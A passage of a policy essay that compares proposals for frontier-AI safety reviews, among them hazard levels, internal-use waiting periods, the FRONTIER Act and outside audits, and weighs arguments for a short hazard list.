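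Publicity adds to the imbalance because people look harder for the kind of incident they have just heard about. After the Hugging Face case, Anthropic sensibly searched for similar incidents and found real failures. Nobody made a comparable search for manipulation, so the gap between the number of recorded incidents of each kind widened even though the underlying risks had not changed.

### Proposals to widen review

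Some proposals would add hazards to a review, and others would add stages. Experts at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy want to add two hazards, CBRN weapons and automated AI research, and one stage, internal use. In Rosen and O'Brien's collection, Bearman also proposes giving qualified outside testers access to models, since government evaluators may not keep pace with new releases.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned proposal, would have NIST, the Energy Department's laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies set hazard levels for AI within six months. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and each would require its own safeguards. They would be based on the Energy Department's categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels that laboratories follow when handling different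 germs. Teams of federal examiners inside the leading companies would check safeguards while developers build their models, before release.

Under the unsigned framework, AI for high-risk military and intelligence missions would also need a documented risk assessment and independent testing before deployment, much as new weapons do now. Contractors would have to disclose known risks and could face penalties for knowingly hiding serious ones. These requirements might have exposed weaknesses in a system like Maven, but only if the tests included stale data and hurried users.

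The comparison with nuclear facilities is limited because an inspector can weigh plutonium, but nobody has an agreed measure of loss of control over AI. The proposed hazard levels would be tested against real incidents, so they could be most accurate for hacking and least accurate for disasters that have never happened.

Amodei's outline, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), calls for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories and government power to block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. This wait would cover internal use, because it would apply even if the developer never released the model. Amodei opposes a general pause.

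Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) reports that David Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to restrain. The charge fits compulsory assessments better than it fits the wait, because assessments are a heavier burden for small companies, while the wait would mainly hold back the leading companies.

*The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a federal bill from Rep. Trahan's office, uses California's thresholds for casualties and damage, and covers a model's development, storage and use as well as its deployment. According to the office's summary, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), large developers would have to report catastrophic risks from internal use, and the largest would also have to hire a licensed outside verifier. The maximum penalty would be $1 million per violation per day, whereas California's law caps each violation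 at $1 million in total.

On 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, urged Senate leaders to require independent audits and called for more examination of models before both internal and external deployment. Senator Maria Cantwell's plan, in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026), covers other harms from AI as well as catastrophes. A bill that Representative Ted Lieu supports would largely avoid having to choose which hazards to cover by requiring companies to keep the ability to shut down, slow or suspend their models.

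### The case for a short list

Each hazard a review covers needs people who can test for it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines this problem in OpenAI's plan to require a CAISI evaluation before release. Under the plan, CAISI couldn't block a release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The requirement would therefore be only as effective as CAISI's staff and tools allow, and its small budget limits both. If CAISI had to test for six hazards instead of one, it might not finish any of the tests in time.

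Bearman notes that some outside evaluators working with AI companies have struggled to reach firm conclusions in the time they had. But adding biology to a review would require virologists, so it would not take hackers away from their own tests unless the money for both came from a fixed budget. Reviewers could also run a quick screen for several hazards and save full testing for models that raise concern.

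A second argument is that a regime should cover only hazards with clear thresholds, so that developers know what they have to meet and officials can defend a refusal. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that there are no metrics yet for loss of control or self-improving AI, and no body of certified assessors, and it expects building them to take several years. This is a reason to phase those hazards in, but it doesn't justify a list with hacking alone. *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from Sen. Reed's office, describes an earlier plan that was also narrow, because it covered only frontier models, but that named biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats.

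Supporters of a short list can also argue that it gives officials fewer pretexts for political interference. If reviews covered harmful manipulation, for example, an administration could call a chatbot manipulative because it disliked the chatbot's politics. The unsigned framework is meant to prevent such interference by limiting its examiners to national security and keeping them out of content moderation and business decisions.

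However, officials can interpret "national security" broadly, and a short list of hazards restrains them only if they have to stick to it. In June 2026 the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models without publishing a finding about any hazard. Requiring officials to publish their reasons before they restrict a model would guard against such interference better than leaving biological weapons off the list.
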